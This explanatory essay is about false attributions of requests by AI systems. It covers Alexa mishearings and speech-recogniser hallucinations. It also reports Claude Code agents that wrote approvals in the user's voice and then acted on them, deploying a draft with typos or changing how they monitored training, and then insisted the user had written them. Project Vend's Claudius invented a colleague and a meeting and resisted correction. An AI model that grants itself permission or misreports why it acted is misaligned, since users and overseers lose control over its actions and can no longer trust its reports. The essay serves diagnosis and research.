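The voice history in those homes should have contained a recording of Patton's voice and a transcript with "Alexa" and something close to "order me a dollhouse". An owner who played the recording would have known at once what had happened, but a language model working from the transcript would have had no reason to suspect that the speaker was a television presenter.

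By 2020 Amazon had a defence against broadcasts triggering its devices. Schönherr and colleagues found that their Echo compared incoming sound with 50 stored acoustic fingerprints, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products, and that Amazon's servers used a larger collection. If someone says "Alexa" on live television, Amazon can also detect that many devices have reacted to the same sound at once and tell them to stop. Neither method helps when the misleading sound comes from a conversation in one kitchen.

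#### The message of 2018

In May 2018 the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported that an Echo in Portland, Oregon, had recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The employee phoned to warn them and proved he had the recording by mentioning their talk about hardwood floors.

Amazon's explanation required four mishearings in a row:

1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo started listening.
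2. The system took what followed for a request to send a message.
3. Alexa asked aloud who should receive it, and the system matched part of the conversation to a name in the couple's contacts.
4. Alexa asked whether that name was right, and the system took another fragment for a yes.

Amazon called this an unlikely string of events and said it was looking for ways to make it even less likely. The four mishearings were probably not independent, because the first two made the others more likely. The whole chain was therefore probably more likely than multiplying their separate chances would suggest. With a made-up chance of one in a hundred for each, multiplying would give one in 100 million. People who did not notice the device starting to listen would keep talking, so it would keep receiving speech. After asking for a name, a system of this kind also has reason to compare whatever comes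 next with the contact list, and after a yes-or-no question it needs only something that resembles a yes.

The woman told KIRO that the Echo had been right beside her and had never asked for permission to send anything. If Amazon's account is correct, the device asked twice and she did not hear it. The transcripts would have supported Amazon, because they would have shown a request to send a message, a recipient and a confirmation. An assistant with those transcripts in its context could have answered "Why did you send that?" with details that all matched the record, though only the audio would have revealed that two people were discussing their floor.

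### Words that nobody said

Transcription hallucinations can occur even when nobody is speaking and the recording contains only a fan or silence. A modern recogniser produces text one token at a time, as a language model does, but each choice depends on the audio as well as on the tokens already written. When speech is clear, the audio largely determines each choice. A hum contains almost no information about words, so the choice depends mostly on which texts were common in training. If the training material rarely paired silence with an empty transcript, a complete sentence can be more probable than an empty transcript. After the first wrong word, more are likely to follow because the recogniser favours words that continue the sentence.

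*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) reports tests of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, in the versions available in 2023. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that appeared nowhere in the audio. The researchers classed 38% of these invented passages as harmful, for example because they described violence. The errors were more common for speakers with longer pauses, including many people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

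In the 2025 paper *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański and colleagues gave Whisper many kinds of noise and found that certain phrases kept coming back. They then used a list of these phrases to clean up transcripts. In *Calm-Whisper*, also from 2025, Wang and colleagues found that three of the 20 attention heads they examined (components that determine which earlier material affects the next word) accounted for more than 75% of the hallucinations on a set of city noises. Retraining those three reduced hallucinations on non-speech sounds by over 80%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary speech.

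These numbers do not apply directly to Alexa. Amazon has not published a comparable rate for its own recogniser. A smart speaker also sends audio for transcription only after something has activated it, while people often give Whisper long recordings full of pauses. The invented phrases would probably differ too. Whisper learned from audio on the web, and the phrases it invents often resemble video captions, such as thanks to the viewer for watching. A recogniser trained mainly on requests to smart speakers would presumably produce those instead, and "turn on the light" is one of the most common.

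Recognisers more often change real words than invent them from noise. Mahmood and colleagues counted 40 transcription errors in their 2,552 exchanges. One participant asked about "Joe Biden's family, his parents". Alexa transcribed this as "virus family, his parents" and replied with a passage about the Mayaro virus. If he had asked why, the answer "You asked about a virus family" would have matched the transcript.

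Saraswat and colleagues describe a related error, in which a recogniser "rounds" unclear speech to the nearest valid phrase. They check for it by transcribing the same audio with a second model. If the two transcripts disagree, the first may be a guess that only looks reliable. They found this was common among the unintentional activations their classifier missed.

Users can find all these errors in the voice history, but only if it still contains the recording. If the transcript reads "turn on the light" and the recording is of a humming refrigerator, the user can hear that nobody gave the command. Customers who tell Amazon not to save recordings have only the transcript, which shows the same command the assistant cites. Mahmood and colleagues note that researchers who rely on usage logs have the same difficulty, because speech recognition errors are often impossible to spot in the text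 alone. Some log entries in earlier research contained only "Text not available" or "Unknown" instead of a transcript.

### Listening on after a reply

Follow Up Mode lets people keep talking to Alexa without repeating the wake word, so a remark to another person only has to resemble a command for Alexa to mistake it for one. On some Echo devices with screens, people can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word if the camera detects them facing the screen. Amazon says Follow Up Mode stays on after customers leave Alexa+ unless they have turned it off.

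The Notebookcheck reviewer whose cooking timer disappeared while he was talking with his parents blamed Follow Up Mode, and he wrote that Alexa+ misinterpreted other people's conversations quite often. However, he described the mode as listening for a few seconds after an answer, and Alexa spoke again a few minutes after confirming the timer, so the mode alone would not have left the microphone open that long. An ordinary false activation could have come first, or he may have misjudged the interval.

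In either case, the voice history should contain a clip of the family talking and a transcript that the system mistook for an instruction to cancel. Amazon groups requests into one "chat" if Alexa determines that they are related, so the stray remark might be listed with the genuine request for the timer. If the harness passes the same grouping to the model, its input would show a user setting a timer and then cancelling it, which is a common sequence.

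Mahmood and colleagues found only 15 unintended activations across the 15 homes they studied, even though all had Follow Up Mode switched on. That is mildly reassuring, but most participants lived alone, and the study used the older Alexa. There seems to be no published count for Alexa+ in busier households.

### Causes with no speech at all

A lamp can also come on without any input from the microphone. The most obvious cause is a routine that somebody set up and forgot. Alexa can also act on what Amazon calls hunches, which are guesses about what the household would want, based on the state of the devices, earlier interactions with Alexa and other signals, such as the user's location. Most people know hunches as suggestions, but Alexa can carry out certain types by itself, and Amazon turns on some of these automatic actions by default. Amazon's example is switching off lights when everyone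 is out, so a hunch better explains a lamp that went off than one that came on.

Automatic grouping is easier to overlook. According to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Automatic Grouping?*, Alexa adds devices to groups based on their names or on how people typically use them together, and this feature is also on by default. A light may end up in a group with a smart plug that powers a fan in the same room. Someone who turns on that group, thinking only of the fan, may turn on the light too.

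Some causes lie outside Alexa. Another person may have used the lamp maker's app, a wall switch or a different assistant linked to the same lamp. Many smart bulbs are also set to turn on when power returns after a cut, so that people can still use an ordinary wall switch. A brief power failure at night can therefore turn on a bedroom light without a command.

Amazon's Smart Home Device History shows customers status and usage information from the last 30 days. Alexa may receive this information even when nobody used Alexa to change the device, so the history could show when a lamp came on after somebody pressed a switch. Amazon does not say that the history shows who or what caused a change.

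| Cause | Voice history | Other records | Would "you asked me to" match the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine started by a schedule or sensor | No request | The routine's settings; the time the lamp changed | No, although somebody once set up the routine |
| Automatic action based on a hunch | No request | The Hunches settings; the time the lamp changed | No |
| Automatic grouping | A genuine request for the group or for something else in it | The group's list of devices; several devices changing at once | Partly, because the user spoke but did not have the lamp in mind |
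| Maker's app, wall switch or another assistant | No request | The time the lamp changed, if its maker reports it; the maker's own logs | No |
| Power returning after a cut | No request | Possibly a change of state; often other devices restarting at the same time | No |

In four of these five cases, the user made no request that the model could find. If the assistant cites one anyway, it has either confused this event with an earlier request or invented it.

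A vague record could still lead the model to cite a command nobody gave. Amazon's log label "voice interaction" does not always mean that anybody spoke. If a harness gives the model an entry with that label, "you asked me to" is a natural reading of it. Amazon has not published what its models are given when a customer asks about a past action, so it is unclear whether this happens in Alexa+.

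## Transcripts in which the assistant's own words became the user's request

Amazon has not published the text that Alexa+ works from, but programmers can see much of the text that coding agents work from. A coding agent is a language model set up to edit files, run commands and publish software. The user types commands, so the agent can't mishear them, and the user can scroll up to check any instruction the agent claims to have received. In several sessions from 2026, the transcript did contain the message that the agent attributed to the user, but the agent had written it itself.

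### Five typos and a deployment

Dwyer (2026) reported the clearest case in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, in the same month as the Alexa+ light incident. Dwyer, a programmer, had for months let coding agents work on his less important websites without having to ask permission at each step. On January 27 he noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, had begun to confuse whose turn it was to speak.

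Dwyer had asked the assistant to run a preview of an article he was writing and list the five worst typos or errors. It found five. Then, with no input from him, it wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It followed that instruction and published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked whether it had done this, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed all five errors and published the article again.

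The answer was half right. The agent had apparently acted on a message asking for the deployment, but it had written that message itself and only afterwards attributed it to Dwyer. None of the three possibilities for the lamp covers this. Nobody misheard Dwyer, and the agent did not invent the request afterwards to explain an action that had another cause. A fabricated request can therefore be the real cause of an action.

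The agent conceded the typos but maintained its claim about who had spoken. Although this would have satisfied someone who only wanted a clean article, it would have misled anyone who wanted to know why an unfinished draft had gone online.

Dwyer's second example was less harmful. He had asked Claude Code to find cheap flights, and it covered only some of the routes. It asked whether to search again for the rest or whether this was enough, then answered in Dwyer's voice, "That's enough, thanks!" Still writing as Dwyer, it made small talk about a solved captcha, picked out an $875 fare between Amsterdam and Johannesburg as the best deal, and said he would check the Paris route by hand. Dwyer had no such plan. He does not mention asking the agent about this message, so the example shows an invented user reply but no defence of it.

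### Approvals that nobody gave

Three months later, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added cases from other people. One is a screenshot from a Reddit forum for users of Anthropic's products, in which Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" and then claimed that the user had given the instruction. An H100 is an expensive Nvidia chip for AI work that programmers usually rent by the hour. Tearing one down means shutting down the rented machine and possibly losing whatever is on it. Dwyer does not say whether the agent did this. The screenshot is weaker evidence than his own session because he was not there and knows only what the user posted.

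The other case is better documented. *Translating non-trivial codebases with Claude* describes how the programmer Janus used Claude Code to translate a program from Haskell into Clojure. He describes the project as a success and links to transcripts of his sessions. During the work, the agent asked, "Shall I commit this progress?", that is, save the changes to the project's permanent history. By his account, several background commands then finished, and Claude Code treated their notices as input from him. The agent answered its own question with a yes and praised a discovery it had made earlier.

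Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, describes the same thing in another setting in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*. He and a colleague had left Claude Code running in a loop to check periodically on another model's training. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message labeled as a human's and obeyed it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the training, and it followed them. He saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

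A reader of Young's post added an excerpt from a session in late March. The agent had asked whether to commit some work. After a notice that a subagent (a second copy of the model working on part of the task) had finished an experiment, the next line was "Yes, please commit", followed by an instruction to change a default setting. The user interrupted to say they hadn't written this. The agent called it strange, agreed that the message wasn't the user's, and reported that it had made no changes. The excerpt supports this, as it shows that the agent had only read one file before the interruption.

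One agent insisted that the user had spoken, and another disowned the message as soon as the user objected. Two conversations with different content can't establish whether this was because Dwyer asked a question while the other user made a flat statement, and the same model might have answered differently on a second attempt.

The invented users are very agreeable. They approve the commit, accept the typos and tell the agent it has done enough. A commenter on Young's post worries that a model might learn to give itself permission this way, for example to skip a difficult test, and so get around an instruction while appearing to obey one.

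Other explanations don't require the agent to have a motive. Janus mostly typed "Continue" and "Yes please" while he watched his agent work, and after a dozen such replies, another yes is the most probable continuation of the text. Dwyer also suspected that people only notice the fault when the agent has given itself permission for something bad. If it invented a "no, leave it", usually nothing would happen, and few people would post a screenshot of that.

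### What the harness puts under the user's label

An agent can say "that was your message" about its own words only if something produces a sentence the user did not write and the model then attributes it to the user. Dwyer first blamed the harness, which he thought was labelling the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. That would explain why the model answered so confidently. On this view, the model would be accurately reporting a faulty record, much like an assistant with a misheard command in its context.

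Harnesses put text that no person wrote under the user's role label. In Claude's message format, the output of a tool call comes back inside a user message, although a tag marks it as a tool result. In an example from Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, a page for developers, a user asks for a test run, and the next user message contains only the results (twelve passed, none failed). According to the same page, the model treats a user message as coming from the end user.

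*role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) analyzes 88 Claude Code conversations containing 17,305 events labeled as the user's.

| What the event contained | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a tool call | 14,960 | 86.4% |
| A reminder inserted by the harness | 632 | 3.7% |
| A call to a stored set of instructions | 48 | 0.3% |
| At least one of these | 15,009 | 86.7% |
| None of these, so plausibly typed by a person | 2,296 | 13.3% |

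The first three rows add up to more than the fourth because an event can contain several kinds of text. Some events with a reminder also included words the user had typed, so the human share may be slightly higher than 13.3%. All the data comes from one person's work, and somebody whose agent ran fewer commands would get a lower figure than 86.7%. The analysis treats the labelling as a design choice, not a bug. In the same collection, most user events from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were human input, because Codex stores tool output separately.

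The figure overstates the problem, because all but 49 of the 15,009 events contained tool output, and a page of test results is hard to mistake for a remark by the user. The events also averaged about 170 per conversation, so if the label alone were enough to confuse the model, people would see invented requests constantly. It seems more likely that the label makes a mistake possible but something else has to trigger it.

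The harness explanation also doesn't fit the wording of the messages well. A model's written reasoning typically restates the task and considers what to do next, and doesn't usually include thanks. A mix-up with a subagent would fit a little better, since the main agent gives its subagents instructions and may well phrase them as a user would. Dwyer had the impression that Claude Code was using subagents more often and less well around the time the trouble began. "Leave them as is. Please deploy" could be such an instruction that ended up in the wrong place. But this wouldn't explain the message saying that the speaker will check the Paris flights themselves, because a main agent would not tell a subagent that.

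#### A case with a diagnosis

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is the only product here whose makers investigated a report and publicly explained what had gone wrong. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), a thread on the company's forum, a user described a late-May session with Claude Opus 4.7 in which the agent offered options A, B and C. A message in Chinese then appeared, with a date, time and time zone, that read "I choose B". The user had not sent it, but the agent responded as though they had. Other messages the user had not written were instructions to stop, or to continue because the agent's last reply had been interrupted.

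Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. In the first, the harness (the program on the user's computer) wrongly appended the message about an interruption even when the reply was complete, so the model continued. In the second, the model copied into its own reply the tags that normally surround a user's message. The harness did not neutralise them, so the result could look like a real message. Together, the bugs created a loop of repeated requests that counted against the customer's paid allowance.

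The staff later wrote that the false interruptions had become much less common in newer versions, but that they were still tracking the fake user messages. This would make sense if the fake messages came partly from the model, since it is much harder to stop a model from writing a particular kind of sentence than to correct a program that sends the wrong one. The invented "I choose B" shows that a request nobody made can have an exact time attached, like the 8:38 PM that Alexa+ cited.

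### Sentences that read like a user's

The rival explanation is that the model misreads an accurate record. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that language models infer who is speaking more from how a passage reads than from its role label. "Please deploy" sounds like something a user would write, so a model may later attribute it to the user and reply "That was your message", even if the harness correctly labelled it as the assistant's.

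This explains the false attribution but not why the model wrote the sentence. It did so partly because a language model learns from text with many speakers and can continue any of them. Later training teaches it to write only the assistant's part. As a safeguard, chat software stops and waits for the user when the model produces a special marker that ends its turn. The safeguard fails if the model writes the user's answer as ordinary text before the marker, because the software treats that text as part of the assistant's turn.

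In two of the transcripts, the harness seems to have created an opportunity for the model to write the user's reply. Janus's agent and the one in the reader's excerpt had each asked a question, and only the user could sensibly speak next. Then a background job finished, and the harness gave the model another turn. Its context now contained a question and an automatic notice but no answer. "Yes, please commit" naturally follows such a question, so the model wrote it. In Young's monitoring loops, too, the model keeps getting turns while no human is present. Dwyer does not mention any notice before the message about the typos, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

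In the reader's excerpt, the screen shows one symbol before everything the user types and another before the agent's replies and notices. "Yes, please commit" has the agent's symbol, so the harness did not display it as the user's message. The model may have received different labels from those on the screen, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Better evidence that the model can do this by itself comes from ordinary chat, with no code, subagents or background jobs. In late July 2026, people found that Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, sometimes wrote text in the user's voice when a message broke off as if more would follow. Nicholls (2026), in *What Claude Saw Below*, produced several hundred such replies. Whenever Nicholls asked a follow-up question, the model insisted that Nicholls had written the text. Nicholls soon stopped asking, so there were probably few follow-ups, and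 a message that deliberately trails off is not a normal request. But Dwyer had seen the same two errors half a year earlier, in older models.

Models can also handle this situation correctly. In Willison, *Claude Code transcript*, an automatic check reported that one change had not been sent to the remote copy of the project and included an instruction to send it. The model noted in its written reasoning that the user had not approved this, and told the user it was still waiting for approval. The instruction ought to have made a mistake more likely than a bare message that a job had finished would have. Nobody has published a count of how often agents get this right.

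The two explanations are compatible. In the sessions with background notices, the harness gave the model a turn at a bad moment, and the model filled it with an invented message. Telling the two causes apart in a particular case requires the exact text sent to the model, including its labels. A user label on the invented message would mean the harness had misidentified the speaker, while an assistant label would mean the model had misread correct information.

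### Dwyer's second thoughts and Anthropic's response

At first Dwyer assumed the fault would pass. He had seen it a few times in one day and then not for months. In his April article he still blamed the harness, and he insisted that the fault was different from a hallucination or an agent with too many permissions. Then the article reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and the replies made him less sure. In an update, he noted that people had seen similar problems in other interfaces and with other models, including on ChatGPT's website. A bug in Claude Code cannot explain those cases. Some people had also noticed that the trouble tended to start as a conversation approached the model's length limit.

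Both observations suggest that the fault lies in the model, though neither is decisive. ChatGPT also has a harness, which could have its own bug. Long conversations can strain a harness as well as a model, because the harness may have to shorten or summarise them. The reports are also anecdotes from people who had just read an article about the fault. Still, if unrelated products show the same behaviour, a shared weakness of language models is a simpler explanation than several companies making the same programming error.

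Dwyer had hoped that Anthropic would fix the fault and publish an investigation, but doubted that it would. The company does not seem to have explained the invented messages publicly. The closest it has come is *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), which responded in April to two months of complaints that the agent had got worse. Willison (2026), in a blog entry of the same title, summarised its conclusion that three faults in the harness were to blame, not the models.

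One of those faults is indirectly relevant, because a model without its earlier reasoning has less to go on when somebody asks why it did something. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a conversation after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. Dwyer's agent published his typos two months before the change, so the bug cannot account for that incident.

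Another change by Anthropic might help, although the company gives other reasons for it. With Claude Opus 4.8, developers can insert a message with the system's label in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic recommends this for facts the software has detected, such as a changed file, mainly because it saves computing costs and gives the message more authority than a user message has. Newer versions of Claude Code already send such messages, judging by Syraxius's *Normalize Claude Code system messages*, a proposed fix for other software that had rejected the unfamiliar label. If notices about finished jobs are sent this way, the model has one less reason to think the user has spoken, though tool outputs still arrive in user messages.

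The new option can also put a user's words under the system's label. Anthropic suggests doing this when the user types something while the agent is busy, with an introduction stating that the user sent it. A real request may then appear without the user's label, while thousands of lines of test results appear with it. The labels in such a conversation indicate how much weight a message should have, but only roughly who wrote it.

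### A colleague called Sarah

In Dwyer's session, the invented request can be traced to a line on the screen. In an earlier case at Anthropic's offices, a model cited a whole conversation that seems never to have happened.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for paying. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs staff did the physical work. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so it had a tool for keeping notes.

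On the afternoon of March 31, 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with somebody named Sarah at Andon Labs. There was no such person. When a real employee pointed this out, it replied irritably and threatened to look for another restocking service. That night it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't make deliveries or wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff.

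Claudius resolved the situation with another invention, a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place. It wrote in its notes that it had learned at the meeting that somebody had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave the employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

The invented conversation with Sarah had no obvious purpose, and Anthropic mentions no message that the model might have mistaken for hers. The invented meeting, however, provided an answer for people who had been asking all morning why the shopkeeper was claiming to be a person. It fits the definition of confabulation more closely than anything in Dwyer's sessions, because it filled a gap where no true account was available.

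The notes make the problem worse because the model uses them to look up past events once the original messages have dropped out of its context. After the security meeting was in the notes, a later reply could cite it as a record. The model would have had no way to tell it from a real meeting, and checking the notes would have confirmed the false story.

Anthropic says it does not know what triggered the episode. It notes that the setup was somewhat deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when its messages were going through Slack. The model is also several generations old, and this happened once. Still, the episode shows that a model can resist correction without having a sarcastic personality, and while several people are contradicting it at once.

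### From the terminal to the living room

No comparable transcript from Alexa+ is public, so nobody outside Amazon can show that it has ever mistaken its own words for a customer's. The same mistake is probably possible, because a generative voice assistant also depends on role labels. If the harness labeled a notice that a lamp had come on as a user message, or if the model wrote a line in the customer's voice, a later answer could cite a request that was in the model's context but that the customer never made.

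This would be another possible explanation for Marslauncher's conversation, in which Alexa+ found no voice command in its activity log but reported one in the conversation history. If the model had written the request itself, the request would appear in the conversation history but have no recording. But Alexa+ could also have reported a request that was in neither place, and the published replies don't show which happened.

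Other features of the coding sessions are less applicable to voice assistants. Dwyer's agent invented a message in the middle of a task. For a lamp to come on in the same way, Alexa+ would have to be generating text at that moment, which is unlikely in a quiet room where nobody has spoken to it. It is more plausible just after another exchange, or when an automatic event triggers the model. Coding sessions can also last for hours and fill the context with output, whereas most household requests take a sentence or two. Coding agents often stop to ask for approval, which gives the model an opportunity to invent a "yes", but a voice assistant seldom asks before it switches on a light.

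Spoken requests are easier to verify than typed ones because a language model that writes a line of text in the customer's name does not produce a recording of the customer's voice. If a request appears in the assistant's context but a complete voice history has no matching clip, the customer almost certainly did not say it. In Project Vend, the model kept the notes itself, so they could not be used for this kind of check.

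## Experiments on whether models know why they acted

The coding transcripts record what an agent wrote about its own actions. They cannot show whether its explanation was related to the real cause, because nobody controlled the cause. In an experiment, researchers change something that affects a choice, ask for the reason, and compare the answer with the change they made. Psychologists used this method on people long before anyone could try it on a language model.

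### People who explained choices they had not made

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

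The psychologists found this effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers through the smell of the clothes. In a more carefully planned study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer (Tide, for the detergent) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited them as the reason for their answers. Instead, they said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

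Nisbett and Wilson also retell a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Most said the idea had just come to them, and one psychology professor described a vision of monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third eventually mentioned the hint. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew was no help, and all of them credited that hint instead.

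People may answer "why?" with whatever usually explains such behaviour. If so, outsiders should give the same explanations, and there is some evidence that they do. In studies of emergencies that Nisbett and Wilson cite, people were less likely to help when other witnesses were present, but denied that the others had influenced them. People who only heard the experiments described also thought that other witnesses would make no difference, so taking part had not given the participants a better explanation than outsiders had.

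These studies do not show how often people are wrong about their reasons in daily life. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they admitted that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. The word-pair study also does not show which students were wrong. About one in ten would have given the intended answer without the word pairs, so a student who cited his mother's detergent may have been right.

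In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained that no research programme had continued the work of the original *Telling More Than We Can Know*, although it was perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies. To address this, they used choice blindness, an experiment that can show an individual giving reasons for a choice he or she never made.

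In the original version, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Including suspicions they reported afterwards, they detected at most 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to detect than swaps between similar ones.

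The explanations for the wrong face were about as long, detailed and confident as those for faces people had really chosen. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde, which cannot have been the reason for the choice. Others seemed to describe the face originally chosen, such as by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn. So not all the explanations were purely invented, but the participants' confidence did not show which ones were.

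### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the card trick to language models. Companies often train chatbots on people's choices between two answers, and increasingly use language models to make those choices. If the judges do not know what they chose, asking them for reasons is a poor way to check their choices.

Wu first tested 50 people, who read pairs of chatbot answers, picked the better one in each pair and then justified their choice. In four trials per person, the next page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants detected 9% of these swaps. One participant had picked an answer that traced the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

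In the test on models, a model compared two answers, picked one and gave its reasons. It was then calmly told that it had picked the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%.

Most of the models therefore did far better than people, but they had an easier task. The model's choice and its reasons were still in its context, whereas the people could not look back at what they had picked. A model can catch the error by rereading the conversation, without any information about how it made the choice.

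To find out how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu ran the test again with the reasons removed from the context and only the choice left. The error rate rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six still caught almost every false choice. Most of the models therefore did not depend on their earlier reasoning in this way, although Wu's abstract mentions a rise to over 50% as though it were the general result.

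Even the choice alone gives a model a record to check claims against. Wu did not test conversations with no trace of the choice, which is what a voice assistant has when its harness drops the earlier exchange. Models would presumably accept more false claims without that record.

Some models accept choices falsely attributed to them, even with the record in view. In a small pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false attributions, but Wu prints an exchange in which it missed one. The model had preferred answer B as at least an attempt to move towards a solution, and had called answer A unhelpful and repetitive. After the experimenter credited it with choosing A, it described A as focused and clear and B as a confusing tangent. Models were more likely to make this mistake when their original preference was weak.

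In one account of the Alexa+ case, Marslauncher's question had the same structure as Wu's false message because it assumed that the assistant had turned on the light. If a routine had turned it on, the assistant should have rejected that assumption. An assistant that accepted it would have had to come up with a reason for something it hadn't done.

In a separate condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but explicitly pressured it to change its mind. The typical model gave way in about 91% of trials. So a model's ability to catch a calmly stated factual error about a past choice does not show that it will stand by that choice. When a model stands by a false account, there must be some other explanation.

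### A word put into the model's reply

In Wu's experiment, the model could find the right answer in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), an Anthropic study, tested whether a model can also draw on its processing from before it replied.

When a language model reads a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has worked out so far. The model can use these numbers when it processes later tokens, so during a conversation it can draw on more than the visible text.

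To find the numbers that represent a particular word, such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations and subtracted its average activations for other words in the same prompt:

v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

Here a is the activations just before the model begins to reply. Adding a multiple of v to the activations at some point in a conversation makes the model process that part as if the concept of bread were active. Lindsey calls this concept injection.

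The experiment had four steps:

1. The model read a sentence and had to reply with the first word that came to mind.
2. Lindsey replaced the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread".
3. The next message asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually called it an accident, which was correct.
4. Lindsey repeated the conversation with the same text but added the representation of the word to the activations from before the reply. The model now claimed the word as its own more often, and it invented a reason for having thought of it.

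Lindsey did this with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word. In one example the model gave a plausible reason and stuck to it. In the example with "bread", it started to explain the connection, found its own explanation strange and withdrew it.

A model could recognise the inserted word in step 3 either by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" is an unlikely reply, or by checking what it had been preparing to say. The result of step 4 favours the second explanation, because the text was identical and only the earlier activations had changed. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the added concept had garbled its reading.

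In a control experiment, Lindsey added the concept later, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word, and the effect did not appear. It should have appeared if activating the concept of bread during the question were enough to make the model say it had meant the word. The model's answer seems to depend on what it was preparing before it replied.

This is evidence both for and against trusting a model's account of itself. Its normal answer, "that was an accident", depends partly on a real earlier state. But a model given a false earlier state also produces a false history to match. As with the photographs, the explanation sounds like a report of something that happened, but Lindsey had put the word in the reply, and no association with the sentence had led to it.

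The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4, the most capable models tested, though many others showed it to some degree. A separate Claude model judged whether each reply admitted an accident, so some replies may have been misgraded.

A voice assistant could have this kind of access only if the harness kept the earlier conversation, because the activations come from processing that text. If a different model answered the question, it could compute only its own activations, which may have little to do with why the first model called a function. Lindsey did not test either situation.

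### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

Lindsey's best-known figure comes from a different test, in which the model read that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its processing, then had to say whether it detected one and what it was about. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It did better with abstract words such as "justice" or "betrayal". In 100 trials without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed to notice anything.

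So even in favourable conditions, the model failed about four times out of five. The explanation beforehand also helped. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

These successes need not involve self-observation, because an injection could make a model more likely to answer yes to anything. Lindsey tested this by asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the injections did not produce more yeses. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran a similar check on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, and got the opposite result. Injections made the model more inclined to say that it had detected a thought, but they made it almost exactly as inclined to say that humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so its apparent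 detection was entirely a general shift towards yes.

The same researchers then designed a task that the model could not solve through a general shift. They showed it ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one. With the right settings, the model was correct up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers injected the concept in later layers. The small model had usable information about where its processing had changed, but its yes-or-no answers did not reflect it.

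Larger open models performed better on the original question. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested models including Google's Gemma 3 27B and found no false alarms with the standard instructions. Lindsey advised on the study, so it is not a fully independent replication.

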